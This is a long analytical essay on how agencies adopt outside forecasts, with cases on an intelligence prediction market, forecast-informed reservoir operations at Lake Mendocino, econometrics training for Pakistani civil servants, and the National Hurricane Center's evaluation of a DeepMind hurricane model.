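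Mandel did not claim that the reports were as accurate as the market. He proposed a cleaner test, in which analysts working conventionally and market traders would answer the same questions. Until someone runs it, the market's superiority over intelligence reports is plausible but unproven. The Good Judgment Project has a stronger claim, but its reported lead of 25 to 30 percent was over the market, not finished reports.

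For most of the time the market was open, there was little published evidence of its accuracy. Stastny and Lehner published their comparison in 2018, eight years after the market opened and two years before it closed, so an analyst who doubted the market in 2013 could not have read it. About half of Samotin's interviewees said that people did not know how accurate the forecasts were.

### The case for leaving the forecasts alone

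Michael Story, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, argues in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* that even an accurate forecast may answer a question nobody needs answered. He suspects that forecasters blame bureaucracy and ignorance for the limited use of forecasts partly because those explanations flatter them.

Prediction markets and tournaments need players, who want questions with clear rules and a definite answer, such as Story's example of whether North Korea will launch a missile that flies more than 900 miles before a given date. A minister wants to know how worried to be about North Korea and what to do about it. A precise forecast about the missile is relevant but may not help much. Forecasters also have to know about a danger before they can write a question about it, so markets and tournaments are poor at warning of risks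 that no one has yet considered.

The same problem appears in Stastny and Lehner's study, which gives an invented example of a report warning that a country is "more at risk of widespread internal violence". To turn this into a question the market could settle, they asked whether two groups would have a confrontation that killed at least 100 people within a week. A policymaker might care a great deal about the warning but have no use for the probability of that specific confrontation.

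Several officials interviewed by Samotin and colleagues agreed. One said that most major foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 percent. By the cost-loss rule, she is right unless the threshold for action lies between 20 and 40 percent, and officials who have never worked out their threshold cannot tell whether it does.

Two of Story's other arguments matter little here. He says these systems typically cost at least a six-figure sum, but the intelligence agencies are large and well funded. He also says most employees don't enjoy forecasting, but thousands of the agencies' staff signed up, and Story himself says a very large employer needs only its hundred or so keenest forecasters. He also has a competing product to promote, because his Swift Centre sells a mixture of forecasts and written briefings. His point about relevance is still good, though,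 whether or not the market was accurate.

Better questions might have solved part of the problem. Interviewees suggested taking them from the National Security Strategy or from requests by the National Security Council, which advises the president. *Getting it Righter, Faster* (2017), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how a State Department bureau used crowd forecasts from Good Judgment to help decide how much to spend on manual eradication technologies in Colombia. The forecasts had most influence when they differed from what the bureau's staff already believed and when the staff had a method for relating the numbers to their goals. This is a single case, reported by people who favour forecasting, but the forecasting began with a choice the bureau had to make, which was usually not true of the market's questions.

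### Status, blame and the preference for argument

"Agency culture" here means the fairly specific things that analysts stood to lose from crowd forecasts, and what they and their readers expected a good assessment to contain.

Intelligence analysts build their careers on knowing a region or subject in depth, but a prediction market gives a senior specialist's view no extra weight, and the Good Judgment Project weighted people by their past accuracy regardless of rank. One of Samotin's interviewees called crowd forecasting "disruptive" for this reason. An analyst who cited the crowd might also have seemed to admit that amateurs knew as much as she did. The market's participants also had little prestige. One interviewee said he had not used such platforms as an analyst because he thought they were for bored people without a real job.

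Numbers also make mistakes easier to see. Nobody can prove an analyst wrong for writing that a coup is "possible", but if she writes "70 percent" in fifty forecasts, her manager can count how often the predicted events happened. One interviewee thought that middle managers would fear such a record of their errors. Since 2015, official standards have tied words such as "likely" to ranges of probability, but "likely" still covers anything from 55 to 80 percent. In Stastny and Lehner's study, at least two analysts read the same report for 83 of the questions. On 22 of these, their estimates of the probability it implied differed by 50 percentage points or more.

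Fear of blame makes analysts cautious about new methods as well as numbers. An analyst who follows the usual procedure and is wrong can say she did her job, but if she relied on an unfamiliar prediction market, she also has to defend that choice. Samotin's interviewees described managers as averse to this kind of risk, and nobody seems to have offered analysts a large enough reward to offset it.

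The preference for argument is harder to dismiss as self-protection. Agencies expect analysts to explain their sources and assumptions, and policymakers use the explanation to decide what to do. An estimate that a government has a 30 percent chance of falling is more useful to policymakers if they also know what might bring it down. The market let traders exchange their reasons, but according to one interviewee, nobody systematically summarised them for readers.

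There is some evidence that written reasoning has value beyond the forecast it supports. After reading the reports, analysts in Stastny and Lehner's study sometimes revised their own forecasts in the opposite direction from the one the report implied. The new forecast was more accurate in 32 of these 37 cases. The analysts had apparently learned from the report's explanation of causes while rejecting its conclusion. The number of cases is small, but the result gives policymakers a reasonable basis for wanting written arguments. Stastny and Lehner suggest using crowds to estimate what will happen and written analysis to explain why.

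Dislike of mathematics explains at most part of why the agencies made so little use of crowd forecasts. *To Quantify Or Not to Quantify* (2023), by fp21, a group that campaigns for more rigorous foreign policy, describes discomfort and even hostility towards mathematical methods among US officials. But most of the officials in the study by Ciocca and colleagues, which seems to draw on the same 25 interviews as Samotin's, said they preferred percentages to words such as "likely", though they also wanted to see the reasoning.

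Samotin and colleagues believe that senior officials could change analysts' incentives. For example, if the president's daily intelligence briefing included crowd forecasts, analysts would have a reason to cite them. Sixty percent of the interviewees also supported requiring analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement, although some warned that analysts would treat this as a formality. A senior official who championed crowd forecasts might well have helped, but senior involvement made no detectable difference to adoption in the American cities. Senior officials also change jobs, so a champion would probably need to create an office with its own budget before leaving.

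### Cosmic Bazaar and INFER

The British government launched its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. It might be easier to use than its American counterpart because it runs prediction polls instead of a market, works with open-source information, and accepts forecasters from across government and from some allied countries. Forecasters are anonymous and compete in an accuracy ranking, which may reduce the fear of being wrong in public. By April 2021, about 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, and by November the total had reached 19,000.

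Ciocca and colleagues present Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model for the United States. They show that officials took part, but they give no example of a decision that its forecasts changed. Participation is weak evidence of influence, because the American market attracted ten times as many forecasts over its lifetime as Cosmic Bazaar and still had almost no effect on intelligence reports.

In autumn 2021, a deputy director of national intelligence announced that the National Intelligence Council, which had handed back the first market, would launch a new crowd forecasting platform. Its first part, INFER-Public, opened in February 2022 and let members of the public forecast developments in subjects such as AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security ran it with the company Cultivate Labs. As of June 2022, the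 project's organisers planned two more platforms for staff of the civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence community.

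## How do forecasts become part of routine operations?

In the late 1990s, American water managers made little use of seasonal climate forecasts, only slightly more than intelligence analysts later made of crowd forecasts. By 2026, operators at a few western dams were deciding when to release water using forecasts for the coming days rather than months. The official operating manual for the dam at Lake Mendocino, in northern California, now includes their use.

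### Why water managers did not use seasonal forecasts

By the mid-1990s, scientists could forecast up to a year ahead some effects of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that alters rainfall far away. They expected water managers to be early and eager users. To find out why most were not, Rayner and colleagues interviewed more than 120 people in Southern California, the Pacific Northwest and the Washington DC area. They found many of these people through other interviewees, so the study is better evidence of how managers reasoned than of how common each view was.

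Managers most often said that the forecasts were unreliable. But only one interviewee, whose job included evaluating the forecasts, had direct information about how well they had performed. Several managers said they would need at least 90 percent confidence but could give little basis for that number. Some emergency managers said they would want proof of accuracy before taking measures such as sandbagging buildings, yet they had taken the same measures during the 1997 El Niño because the public was worried.

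Rayner and colleagues therefore looked for further reasons in how the agencies worked. Water agencies exist largely to protect their customers from variations in the weather, and they had done this by building more capacity than they usually needed. Around Washington, each agency planned for the worst drought on record. With this reserve, operators could wait until a storm was hours or days away before turning on pumps or releasing water. Some managers thought that replacing leaky pipes would improve reliability far more than any forecast.

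The forecasts were also at the wrong scale. They were for several states at once, while managers wanted to know what would happen in their own watershed. One official in Southern California pointed out that it can rain in one canyon and not in the next. Most operating decisions covered no more than the next three days, and construction plans covered 20 years or more, so a seasonal forecast suited neither.

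Agency culture discouraged experiments. New staff typically needed three to ten years to learn the peculiarities of a water system, and they picked up the agency's habits along the way. Managers judged their own success by the absence of complaints, and one knew he was doing a good job when "the governor's not calling my boss". Rayner and colleagues summarised the incentives that interviewees described:

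| | Established procedure | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | Little attention ("business as usual") | Little attention ("why bother?") |
| Bad outcome | Some attention ("soon forgotten") | A lot of attention ("heads will roll") |

Even managers willing to take the risk might not have had the authority, because water rights, supply contracts and environmental rules limited what they could do. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds and regulates many of the country's dams, also set "rule curves" for water levels that operators had to follow at reservoirs used for flood control. Other agencies often copied methods the Corps had approved, because its approval gave them a defence if something went wrong. Corps officials said a new method took 10 to 15 years to become normal practice.

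Almost everyone thought the forecasts would be useful to somebody else. Water suppliers recommended them to hydroelectric generators, the generators thought emergency managers would benefit, and the emergency managers suggested irrigators. The irrigators already used other seasonal forecasts and wanted at least five years of evidence that the new ones were better.

Forecasts entered some agencies largely unnoticed. A few analysts, usually younger or newer staff, used them to choose which past years to put into their streamflow models, such as earlier El Niño years. One emergency official sent colleagues a daily summary, and most of them did not know that it contained climate forecasts. Rayner and colleagues concluded that an outside forecast is unlikely to have much influence unless someone builds it into tools that staff already use. They expected this to take at least 15 years. Similarly,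 the American cities mostly kept nudges that altered existing letters.

### Were the managers right to ignore the forecasts?

*The Value of Seasonal Climate Forecasts* (2008), a conference paper, argues that in many places the forecasts were not reliable enough to justify changing how agencies ran their reservoirs. A forecast has skill if it is more accurate than a simple guess based on past climate, but even a skillful forecast has value only if it leads to better decisions. In the paper's economic model, a forecast needed surprisingly high skill to improve much on operating rules based on the historical record.

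Under the cost-loss rule, even a skilful forecast is useless if it never moves the probability of a dry winter across an agency's threshold for acting. An agency that already prepares every year for the worst drought on record would do the same with or without the forecast.

Managers who did not know the forecasts' record could not have worked this out, but they may have been right anyway. Other evidence suggests that their complaints about reliability were not the main issue. Rayner, in *Rhythms of Prediction in South Australian Water Resource Management*, cites a study by O'Connor and colleagues in which managers who considered forecasts reliable were no more likely to use them than managers who did not. This would make sense if even a reliable seasonal forecast had little bearing on their decisions, though it also fits the institutional explanation.

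Conservatism cannot be the whole explanation, because the same managers used other forecasts. Most of the American interviewees relied on weather forecasts for the next three days or less. In South Australia, where Rayner interviewed just over 70 people in 2013 and 2014, water users and managers used seven-day forecasts extensively but treated seasonal outlooks as background. The state's water company wanted to avoid public attention as much as its American counterparts did, but it still used a forecast that helped with a decision it had to make that week.

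### The rule book at Lake Mendocino

Lake Mendocino lies behind Coyote Valley Dam, on a branch of the Russian River. The reservoir should be as full as possible by the end of the rainy season, to supply towns, farms and fish through the summer. But it also needs empty space in winter to hold back floods. The Army Corps of Engineers' 1959 manual for the dam balanced these purposes with a line on a graph, known as the guide curve. In midwinter the line stood at 68,400 acre-feet, out of a capacity of 116,500. (An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons.) The local utility, Sonoma Water, controlled releases when the water was below the line, and the Corps controlled them when it was above. When a storm raised the water above the line, the Corps had to release the excess as soon as it safely could, to make room for the next storm.

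The old rules for Lake Mendocino required the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers to release water "regardless of the upcoming weather", according to Nick Malasavage, who heads operations at the Corps's San Francisco District. He is quoted in Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025).

The drawback of this rule became clear after December 2012, when the lake gained a lot of water that the Corps then released. Very little rain fell over the next two years, and the lake's level dropped steeply. *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues, 2020) describes this as what led people to ask whether the Corps could have saved some of the water. The lake was already vulnerable because changes at a hydroelectric project had reduced the water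 reaching it from the neighbouring Eel River by 56 percent since 2006.

The US Army Corps of Engineers allowed its staff to consult forecasts. Its Seattle District relies heavily on river forecasts for real-time decisions, according to the Corps's *Strengthening water partnerships*. Talbot and Yeates (2026), in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, quote a 2016 addition to the Corps's regulations under which operators may plan with forecasts but are to base releases on observed conditions "to the extent practicable". The obstacle at Lake Mendocino was that operators could not keep water above the guide curve on the basis of a dry forecast.

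### The steering committee and the trials

In 2014 a group of agencies and researchers voluntarily formed a steering committee to find out whether forecasts could safely guide reservoir releases, an approach they called forecast-informed reservoir operations (FIRO). Its chairs were Jay Jasperse of Sonoma Water and Marty Ralph of the Center for Western Weather and Water Extremes (CW3E), a research centre at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. By 2020 the committee had 11 members. Three worked for the Corps, including Malasavage, whose district operated the dam. Others came from the National Weather Service's river forecast centre, the federal fisheries agency, the federal Bureau of Reclamation and California's water department.

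The committee needed a much shorter-range forecast than the ones in Rayner's study. If the Corps kept extra water and a large storm approached, it would need about two days to release the water, which would then take one to three days to pass Guerneville, a flood-prone town downstream. The Corps therefore needed three to five days' warning.

This was feasible because every major flood on record on the Russian River has come from an atmospheric river, a long band of water vapour. These bands can extend across half the Pacific, so they are visible well before they reach land. The researchers improved the forecasts by sending aircraft, including some that otherwise fly into hurricanes, to take measurements inside these storms. They checked a standard weather model against 100 past episodes of extreme rain. The model was good at predicting, up to five days ahead, that an episode would occur,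 but it made systematic errors in the amount of rain. Five days was the longest period they examined.

The committee first tested FIRO on paper, using past forecasts. In 2017 it asked the Corps for a "major deviation", which is temporary permission to depart from the manual. The Corps approved the request in the autumn of 2018, as Coleman (2019) announced in *The Corps approves major deviation for Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations effort*. Operators could then store up to 80,050 acre-feet in the lake in midwinter, 11,650 acre-feet above the guide curve.

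A computer tool helped operators decide when to use this space. It used an ensemble, a set of possible streamflows for the next 15 days, to estimate the risk that the lake would rise too high. If the risk was above a set limit, the tool recommended releasing water. Otherwise the water could stay. Operators considered the recommendation but did not have to follow it.

The first year of trials, 2019, had a wet winter with serious flooding downstream, and the second, 2020, was the third-driest in a 127-year record. Jasperse and colleagues report that the lake ended the winter of 2020 with over 11,000 acre-feet more water, or 19 percent more, than it would have held under the old rules. This comparison depends on a calculation of what the Corps would have done under those rules, which were rigid enough to make that fairly predictable. Sonoma Water's *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations* says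 the extra water probably kept the reservoir from going dry in October 2021.

### Rewriting the manual

A deviation expires, so a lasting change required a new manual. The committee compared four ways of using forecasts, by simulating how each would have performed in the past:

| Option | How it uses forecasts | Increase in typical storage on May 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | Replaces the guide curve with a 15-day ensemble | 27% |
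| Hybrid (used in the trials) | Adds a flexible zone to the guide curve, managed with the ensemble | 15% |
| Modified hybrid | Same, but allows more storage from mid-February | 20% |
| Five-day forecast | Chooses between guide curves using a single five-day forecast | 18% |

The committee preferred the modified hybrid for the near term, partly because it explicitly accounted for uncertainty in the forecasts. The committee estimated the annual benefits at $9.4 million. None of the four options significantly changed the expected flood damage to buildings and their contents.

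The US Army Corps of Engineers seems to have chosen something closer to the last option. *Coyote Valley Dam Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025) describes a draft rule that would let operators keep up to 11,650 acre-feet in the flood-control space based on the National Weather Service's single five-day streamflow forecast. If the simulations are right, this simpler approach gives up little water. Sonoma Water still uses the ensemble forecast to recommend releases to the Corps at least once a day in winter and spring.

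The Corps approved the new manual on October 8, 2025, 11 years after the committee first met. Corps officials had told Rayner and colleagues that a new method normally takes 10 to 15 years. The dam's flood-control rules had not changed since 1959. In the 2022 slides *Integration of FIRO and WCMs*, Malasavage described manual updates as "expensive, tedious, contentious, linear". A longer deviation let operators keep using forecasts during the update.

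The new manual kept the legal boundary between the flood-control and water-supply zones but gave operators discretion over part of the space above it. Because operators can still decide to empty that space, the manual permits the use of forecasts without guaranteeing it. This still counts as adoption, because the manual makes a lasting change to how the Corps may decide and operators used their discretion straight away. They increased storage by 20 percent in the first winter under the manual, according to Sonoma Water.

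The committee also proposed that the manual specify how much forecasts would have to improve before operators could use a larger zone. Operators could then make more use of forecasts as accuracy improved, without waiting for another long revision. Few agencies have a rule like this.

### How far the practice has spread

CW3E's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* estimates that, by the end of March 2026, using forecasts had added about 54,500 acre-feet of water to Lake Mendocino since 2017. Lake Sonoma, a larger reservoir in the same river basin, had gained about 76,000 acre-feet since 2023. It was still operating under a temporary deviation from its operating manual, and Sonoma Water hopes to have a new manual by 2030.

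Prado Dam, in Southern California, appears in both the earlier study and the new programme. When Rayner and colleagues did their interviews, the Orange County Water District was already arguing that reliable forecasts and a new flood-control structure upstream would together make it safe to store more water there. The district later formally assessed the idea with the Corps and CW3E. Talbot and Yeates, who hold leading posts in the Corps's programme, report that Prado stored enough extra water for 12,200 homes in 2024 and 1,300 in 2026.

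In July 2026 their list covered 20 dams: 13 in Oregon, six in California and one in Washington. Only Lake Mendocino had a completed manual update. Assessments at other sites had different aims. Those at Lake Oroville and New Bullards Bar, for example, mainly aimed to reduce flood risk downstream, with extra water supply as a possible benefit in drier periods.

Many more dams could be candidates for FIRO. Forbis and Ly (2025), in *Application of forecast‐informed reservoir operations at US Army Corps of Engineers dams*, note that the Corps's manuals can be decades old and may not account for modern forecasts. A 2024 law requires the Corps, as far as practicable, to include FIRO when it updates a manual, and the Corps is screening its dams nationwide to see where the method might work. A full assessment takes about four years, but the Corps has also defined a version that takes about two.

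The claimed benefits are large, but most of the claims come from people who run the programme. Talbot and Yeates value the water gained so far at $124.8 million, compared with $93.4 million spent on research and development. This works out at about $500 for each home supplied for a year, and the total depends heavily on that price. Scripps Institution of Oceanography estimates in *Reservoir management system could save California $150 Million every year* (2026) that the programme could save 100 to 160 billion gallons a year statewide, but most of the dams have yet to change their rules.

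### What differed between refusal and adoption

The most important difference may be the kind of forecast. Lake Mendocino's operators adopted a forecast that covered a single watershed for the next few days and bore directly on whether to release water. Their new rule does not depend on seasonal forecasts, which still face the objections that Rayner and colleagues recorded.

A suitable forecast was probably not enough, though, because the old manual would not have allowed operators to keep the water even with a perfect five-day forecast. The new manual also changed who would take the blame. If an operator keeps water because the forecast is dry and a storm then comes, the operator has followed an approved procedure. In the table of incentives, using a forecast has moved from the "new method" column to the "established procedure" column.

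The other incentives had changed too. Managers in the 1990s saw little reason to use forecasts because their reservoirs and pipes already met their needs. After 2006, Lake Mendocino's water supply became less reliable, so a successful forecast would solve a problem that people had noticed. The Corps, which was responsible for the rule, had been on the committee from early on and already had staff running the dam, so FIRO, unlike the intelligence agencies' prediction market, did not need a new office to take it over. The trials also limited how much extra water operators could hold, which let the Corps test the idea without giving up the whole flood-control space.

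All of these things changed at about the same time and at the same dam, so the case cannot show which of them were necessary. There was no similar reservoir that had equally good forecasts but lacked a committee. Lake Mendocino was also an unusually favourable site, and the committee chose it partly for that reason. Jasperse and colleagues warn that their conclusions apply only to this reservoir. Forecasts of heavy rain are less accurate in the central and southeastern United States, where storms are often smaller. Reservoirs with less reliable late-season inflows may also have more trouble refilling if operators release water for a storm that never comes, although Lake Oroville could always refill after such a mistake in simulations that CW3E summarises.

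The trials provide little evidence about the rarest floods. Operators used forecasts in eight winters from 2019 to 2026, and a flood with a 1 percent chance each year had only about an 8 percent chance of occurring in that time. Rayner and colleagues had worried that a single rare disaster could wipe out the gains from more efficient routine operations. For floods that rare, the evidence that FIRO is safe still comes from simulations.

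## How much in-house expertise does an agency need to use outside work?

The committee at Lake Mendocino could test weather forecasts because its members included engineers who ran the dam and scientists who studied the storms. An agency without such people may be unable to tell whether an outside forecast is any good, though one with many experts may decide it doesn't need outsiders.

### Absorptive capacity

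Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) that a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it depends largely on what its staff already know. They called this ability absorptive capacity. A firm's own research therefore produces new findings and also helps the firm use other people's. If the same is true of agencies, one that dismissed its flood forecasters to save money because a university offered free forecasts might become less able to use those forecasts.

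A simplified version of their model is:

usable knowledge = M + a × E

Here M is what the organisation learns from its own work, E is what outsiders have produced, and a is the share of E that the organisation can absorb. The important assumption is that a rises with M. If E is 100 and an agency with an M of 10 can absorb a tenth of it, the agency has 20 units of usable knowledge, 10 from its own work and 10 from outside. If doubling M to 20 raises a to three-tenths, the total rises to 50. The 10 extra units of in-house knowledge add 30 units to the total, and they would add fewer if outsiders had produced less.

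Cohen and Levinthal also thought that a firm that has not kept up with a field may fail to notice new work there, and so see no reason to catch up. Their data came from American manufacturers, which lose money if they miss a useful invention. Agencies rarely face that penalty, so the theory is plausible for them but not established.

### Why experts may reject outside work

Researchers on innovation call the tendency to reject outside ideas "not invented here". Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen (1982), in *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, studied 50 project teams in a company's research laboratory. Teams whose members had worked together for five years or more performed noticeably worse than newer ones and communicated less with people who could have brought them new ideas. This correlation is as consistent with teams being isolated from outside ideas as with teams rejecting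 them.

The intelligence agencies had plenty of expertise, and their analysts still ignored crowd forecasts that gave a specialist's opinion no extra weight. Expertise can therefore make staff less willing to use outside work, even as it makes them better able to use it. Their rejection may sometimes be justified, because experts are also the people most likely to spot real flaws. Agencies can't tell prejudice from good judgement without knowing how accurate the outside work was, and few keep the records that would show this.

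### Training officials in Pakistan

Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, worked with Pakistan's elite civil service academy to test whether a modest amount of training changes how officials treat evidence. They call the participants "deputy ministers", but the trainees were just entering the service, through an examination that about 200 of 15,000 candidates pass each year.

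In October 2020 each official chose between two books. *Mastering 'Metrics* is an undergraduate introduction to the statistics of cause and effect, and *Mindsight* is a self-help book that served as a placebo. A lottery decided who got which. Officials who asked for the statistics book had a 60 percent chance of receiving it, and the others had a 15 percent chance, so the researchers could compare officials who wanted the same book but received different ones. Everyone wrote two essays of about 1,500 words, one summarising the book and one applying it to their job. In March 2021 each group watched a 30-minute lecture by an author of its book and discussed it. The workshop counted for 5 percent of the academy's graduation requirements.

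The statistics group came to rate quantitative evidence about 1.5 points higher on a five-point scale, but their view of qualitative evidence did not change. They also scored 0.8 standard deviations higher on the academy's research methods assessment, which the researchers did not run.

In May 2021 the researchers asked officials how much public money they would pay for different kinds of information about treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms. Trained officials offered about 300 percent more than the placebo group for the results of a randomised trial, and about a third less for data that only compared schools with and without treatment. Training did not change their offers for a senior bureaucrat's advice. The officials only stated these amounts and did not have to give up another programme to pay them.

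The officials then chose between funding deworming and funding school computer laboratories, a choice that officials of similar rank faced at the time. On average, they had expected deworming to raise later earnings by about 5 percent. The researchers showed them a trial that had found 13 percent, and let them choose again. The share choosing deworming rose from 40 to 80 percent among trained officials and barely changed in the placebo group. The researchers had recommended the computers to everyone, so officials who wanted to please them would have chosen computers. The trained officials who switched were those who had expected an effect below 13 percent, which is consistent with their responding to the trial result.

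In slides with the same title, Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) go beyond hypothetical choices and report what the officials did in their jobs a year after the training. Trained officials were twice as likely to recommend funding for policies backed by a trial, and they recommended three times as much money. The training had no effect on recommendations for policies for which the researchers had supplied no trial evidence.

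These are large effects for one book, two essays and an afternoon online. They were about the same size whether officials had strong or weak mathematics scores, and whether or not they had wanted the statistics book. But Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) publicly registered the study, also as *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, only after running the first experiment, so readers can't check whether the reported outcomes are the ones the team planned to report. A second experiment, with 230 tax officers, was meant to test whether training also raises tax collection. In January 2023 the team had the data but had not analysed them.

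It is also unclear how much the training built absorptive capacity in general. It taught officials to prefer randomised trials, and they did. Hurricane forecasts can't be based on randomised trials, so an official who learned the lesson too simply might undervalue a good one. Training is also not always necessary, since the Brazilian officials in Hjort and colleagues' experiment moved a third of the way towards a new finding without any. Harvard's *Building Capacity to Use Research Evidence (BCURE)*, a document from a programme that trained policymakers, argues that technical skill has to come with motivation and incentives. The Pakistani officials had some of both, because the academy graded their essays and the best writers won prizes.

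### An outside model at the National Hurricane Center

The US National Hurricane Center has far more expertise than a short course could provide. It is part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and issues the official forecasts for storms in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. Its forecasters have long consulted many computer models, most of which solve the physical equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers. In 2025 they began using a model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that instead learns patterns from decades of past weather.

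*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), the technical paper on the model's method, reports that the model's three-day forecasts of a storm's path were about as accurate as two-day forecasts from the company's previous model. It also estimates the forecasts' economic value at different ratios of a precaution's cost to the loss it could prevent. The gain was largest for cheap precautions against large losses, which include most preparations for a cyclone.

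Michigan Public (2025) reports that Google's engineers developed the model in close collaboration with scientists at the Center and Colorado State University. Under a research agreement that NOAA announced, Google supplies forecasts in near real time, and NOAA routinely evaluates new versions and gives feedback. Staff who helped shape a tool may be less inclined to reject it.

### How the Center checks a forecast

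Every six hours while a storm is active, the Center forecasts its position and strength up to 120 hours ahead. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Center scores these forecasts. After the season, analysts reconstruct each storm's actual path. The track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions, and the intensity error is the difference between the forecast and actual wind speeds.

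Some storms are easier to predict than others, so the Center also measures skill:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline is a simple statistical model that uses only the storm's current motion and the behavior of past storms. For Atlantic storms in 2025, its average error at 48 hours was 191.0 nautical miles. The official forecast's error was 49.2 and the DeepMind model's was 41.4, which gives them skill scores of 74 and 78 percent.

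To keep the comparison fair, the Center compares models only on forecasts that all of them made, so that a model's score doesn't improve because it has no forecast for a difficult storm. It also scores the version of each model that forecasters could have had in time. Many models finish running after the official forecast has gone out, so for those the Center takes the previous run and shifts it to match the storm's current position.

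### The results for 2025 and 2026

The table shows average track errors for 2025 in nautical miles. HCCA is the Center's own blend of several models. It gives more weight to models with better records and corrects for each model's known biases.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Atlantic: HCCA | E. Pacific: official | E. Pacific: DeepMind | E. Pacific: HCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
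| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 26.3 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 57.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 81.5 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that the DeepMind model "slightly outperformed" the official forecast in the Atlantic up to 72 hours, although the model's errors were 15 to 18 percent lower from 24 to 72 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the model's advantage appeared at longer lead times and reached 27 percent at 96 hours. The National Weather Service's main global model did much worse than both the DeepMind model and the official forecast, with an Atlantic error of 78.9 miles at 48 hours.

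The DeepMind model did less well on intensity. Its average error at 48 hours was lower than the official forecast's in the Atlantic (12.3 knots against 13.1) but higher in the eastern Pacific (11.5 against 10.3). The official forecasts were also better than the models at predicting when a storm would strengthen rapidly, which is among the hardest and most important things to forecast.

A single season is a small sample. The 48-hour comparison covers 251 forecasts across the two regions, but many of them concern the same few storms. The model also arrived too late for the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific.

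The Center has not yet published its verification for 2026. The best available figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief there, and run to September 6. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that the model was again the most accurate on track, with errors up to 30 percent lower than the official forecast's at five days. On intensity, it matched the official forecast, and HCCA beat both. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) reports only one Atlantic hurricane all season, so most of this evidence probably comes from the Pacific.

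### What role the model has now

Dan Brown, who heads the Center's operations, told the news agency AFP that forecasters began using AI models in late June 2025. He said the Center added the DeepMind model to some of its blends of track and intensity models in 2026 (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times). This counts as adoption because forecasters consult those blends in their normal work. Adoption took about a year from the first operational use, compared with 11 years for the manual at Lake Mendocino.

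At the National Hurricane Center, a human specialist still writes the official forecast and can overrule any model. Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, is an example of how forecasters and models can work together. According to the developer's account, Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026), older models' forecasts shifted between a weak storm hitting Haiti and a stronger one heading for Jamaica. Five days ahead, the DeepMind model gave an 80 percent chance that the storm would reach Jamaica at Category 5, the highest strength. Forecasters had by then spent months checking the model and were willing to give it weight. Four days before landfall, the official forecast put a major hurricane over western Jamaica with an error of only 11 nautical miles, according to a NOAA review. But one success proves little about a model, and the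 Center's science officer, Wallace Hogsett, says older models did better on other storms.

### Do the forecasters still underuse it?

If forecasters had copied the DeepMind model in the eastern Pacific in 2025, their four-day track errors would have been about a quarter smaller. They could not have known this at the start of the season. By 2026 they had a year's results, but there was still a gap between their errors and the model's.

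Attachment to their own product might explain some of it. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the official forecast is the most skilful and surpasses any individual model. His claim is inconsistent with the 2025 track errors. But he was urging the public to follow official warnings, which is sensible advice whichever forecast has the lowest average error.

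The other explanation is that forecasters want steadiness as well as accuracy. A model's predicted track can swing back and forth every six hours, and a county can't order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again. Local 10 says the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, the DeepMind model had the lowest average track error, but its forecasts jumped around. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. It is still unclear whether steadiness is worth that much accuracy. The Center's published comparison of consistency covers older models and leaves out DeepMind's.

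### What made a quick judgement possible

The Center makes the same decision repeatedly and learns within five days whether it was right. In 2025 it issued 538 forecasts for the two regions. By contrast, the main study of the intelligence agencies' prediction market covered 99 questions.

The Center also had a baseline and a record of past errors. In the eastern Pacific, the official track forecasts of 2025 set accuracy records from 24 to 120 hours ahead. The baseline's errors were also 5 to 15 percent smaller than usual for most lead times, so the storms were probably easier to predict. An agency with no baseline might have given the new model all the credit. The Center already scored more than a dozen models every year, so adding another took little extra work. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) presented preliminary findings while the season was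 still winding down.

Records are of little use without staff who can interpret them. In 2025, the AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted hurricane tracks better than the official forecast did, but it had no skill at predicting intensity (Local 10, *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game*, 2026). An agency that judged the model on tracks alone, or that trusted AI models as a class, could have badly underestimated a dangerous storm.

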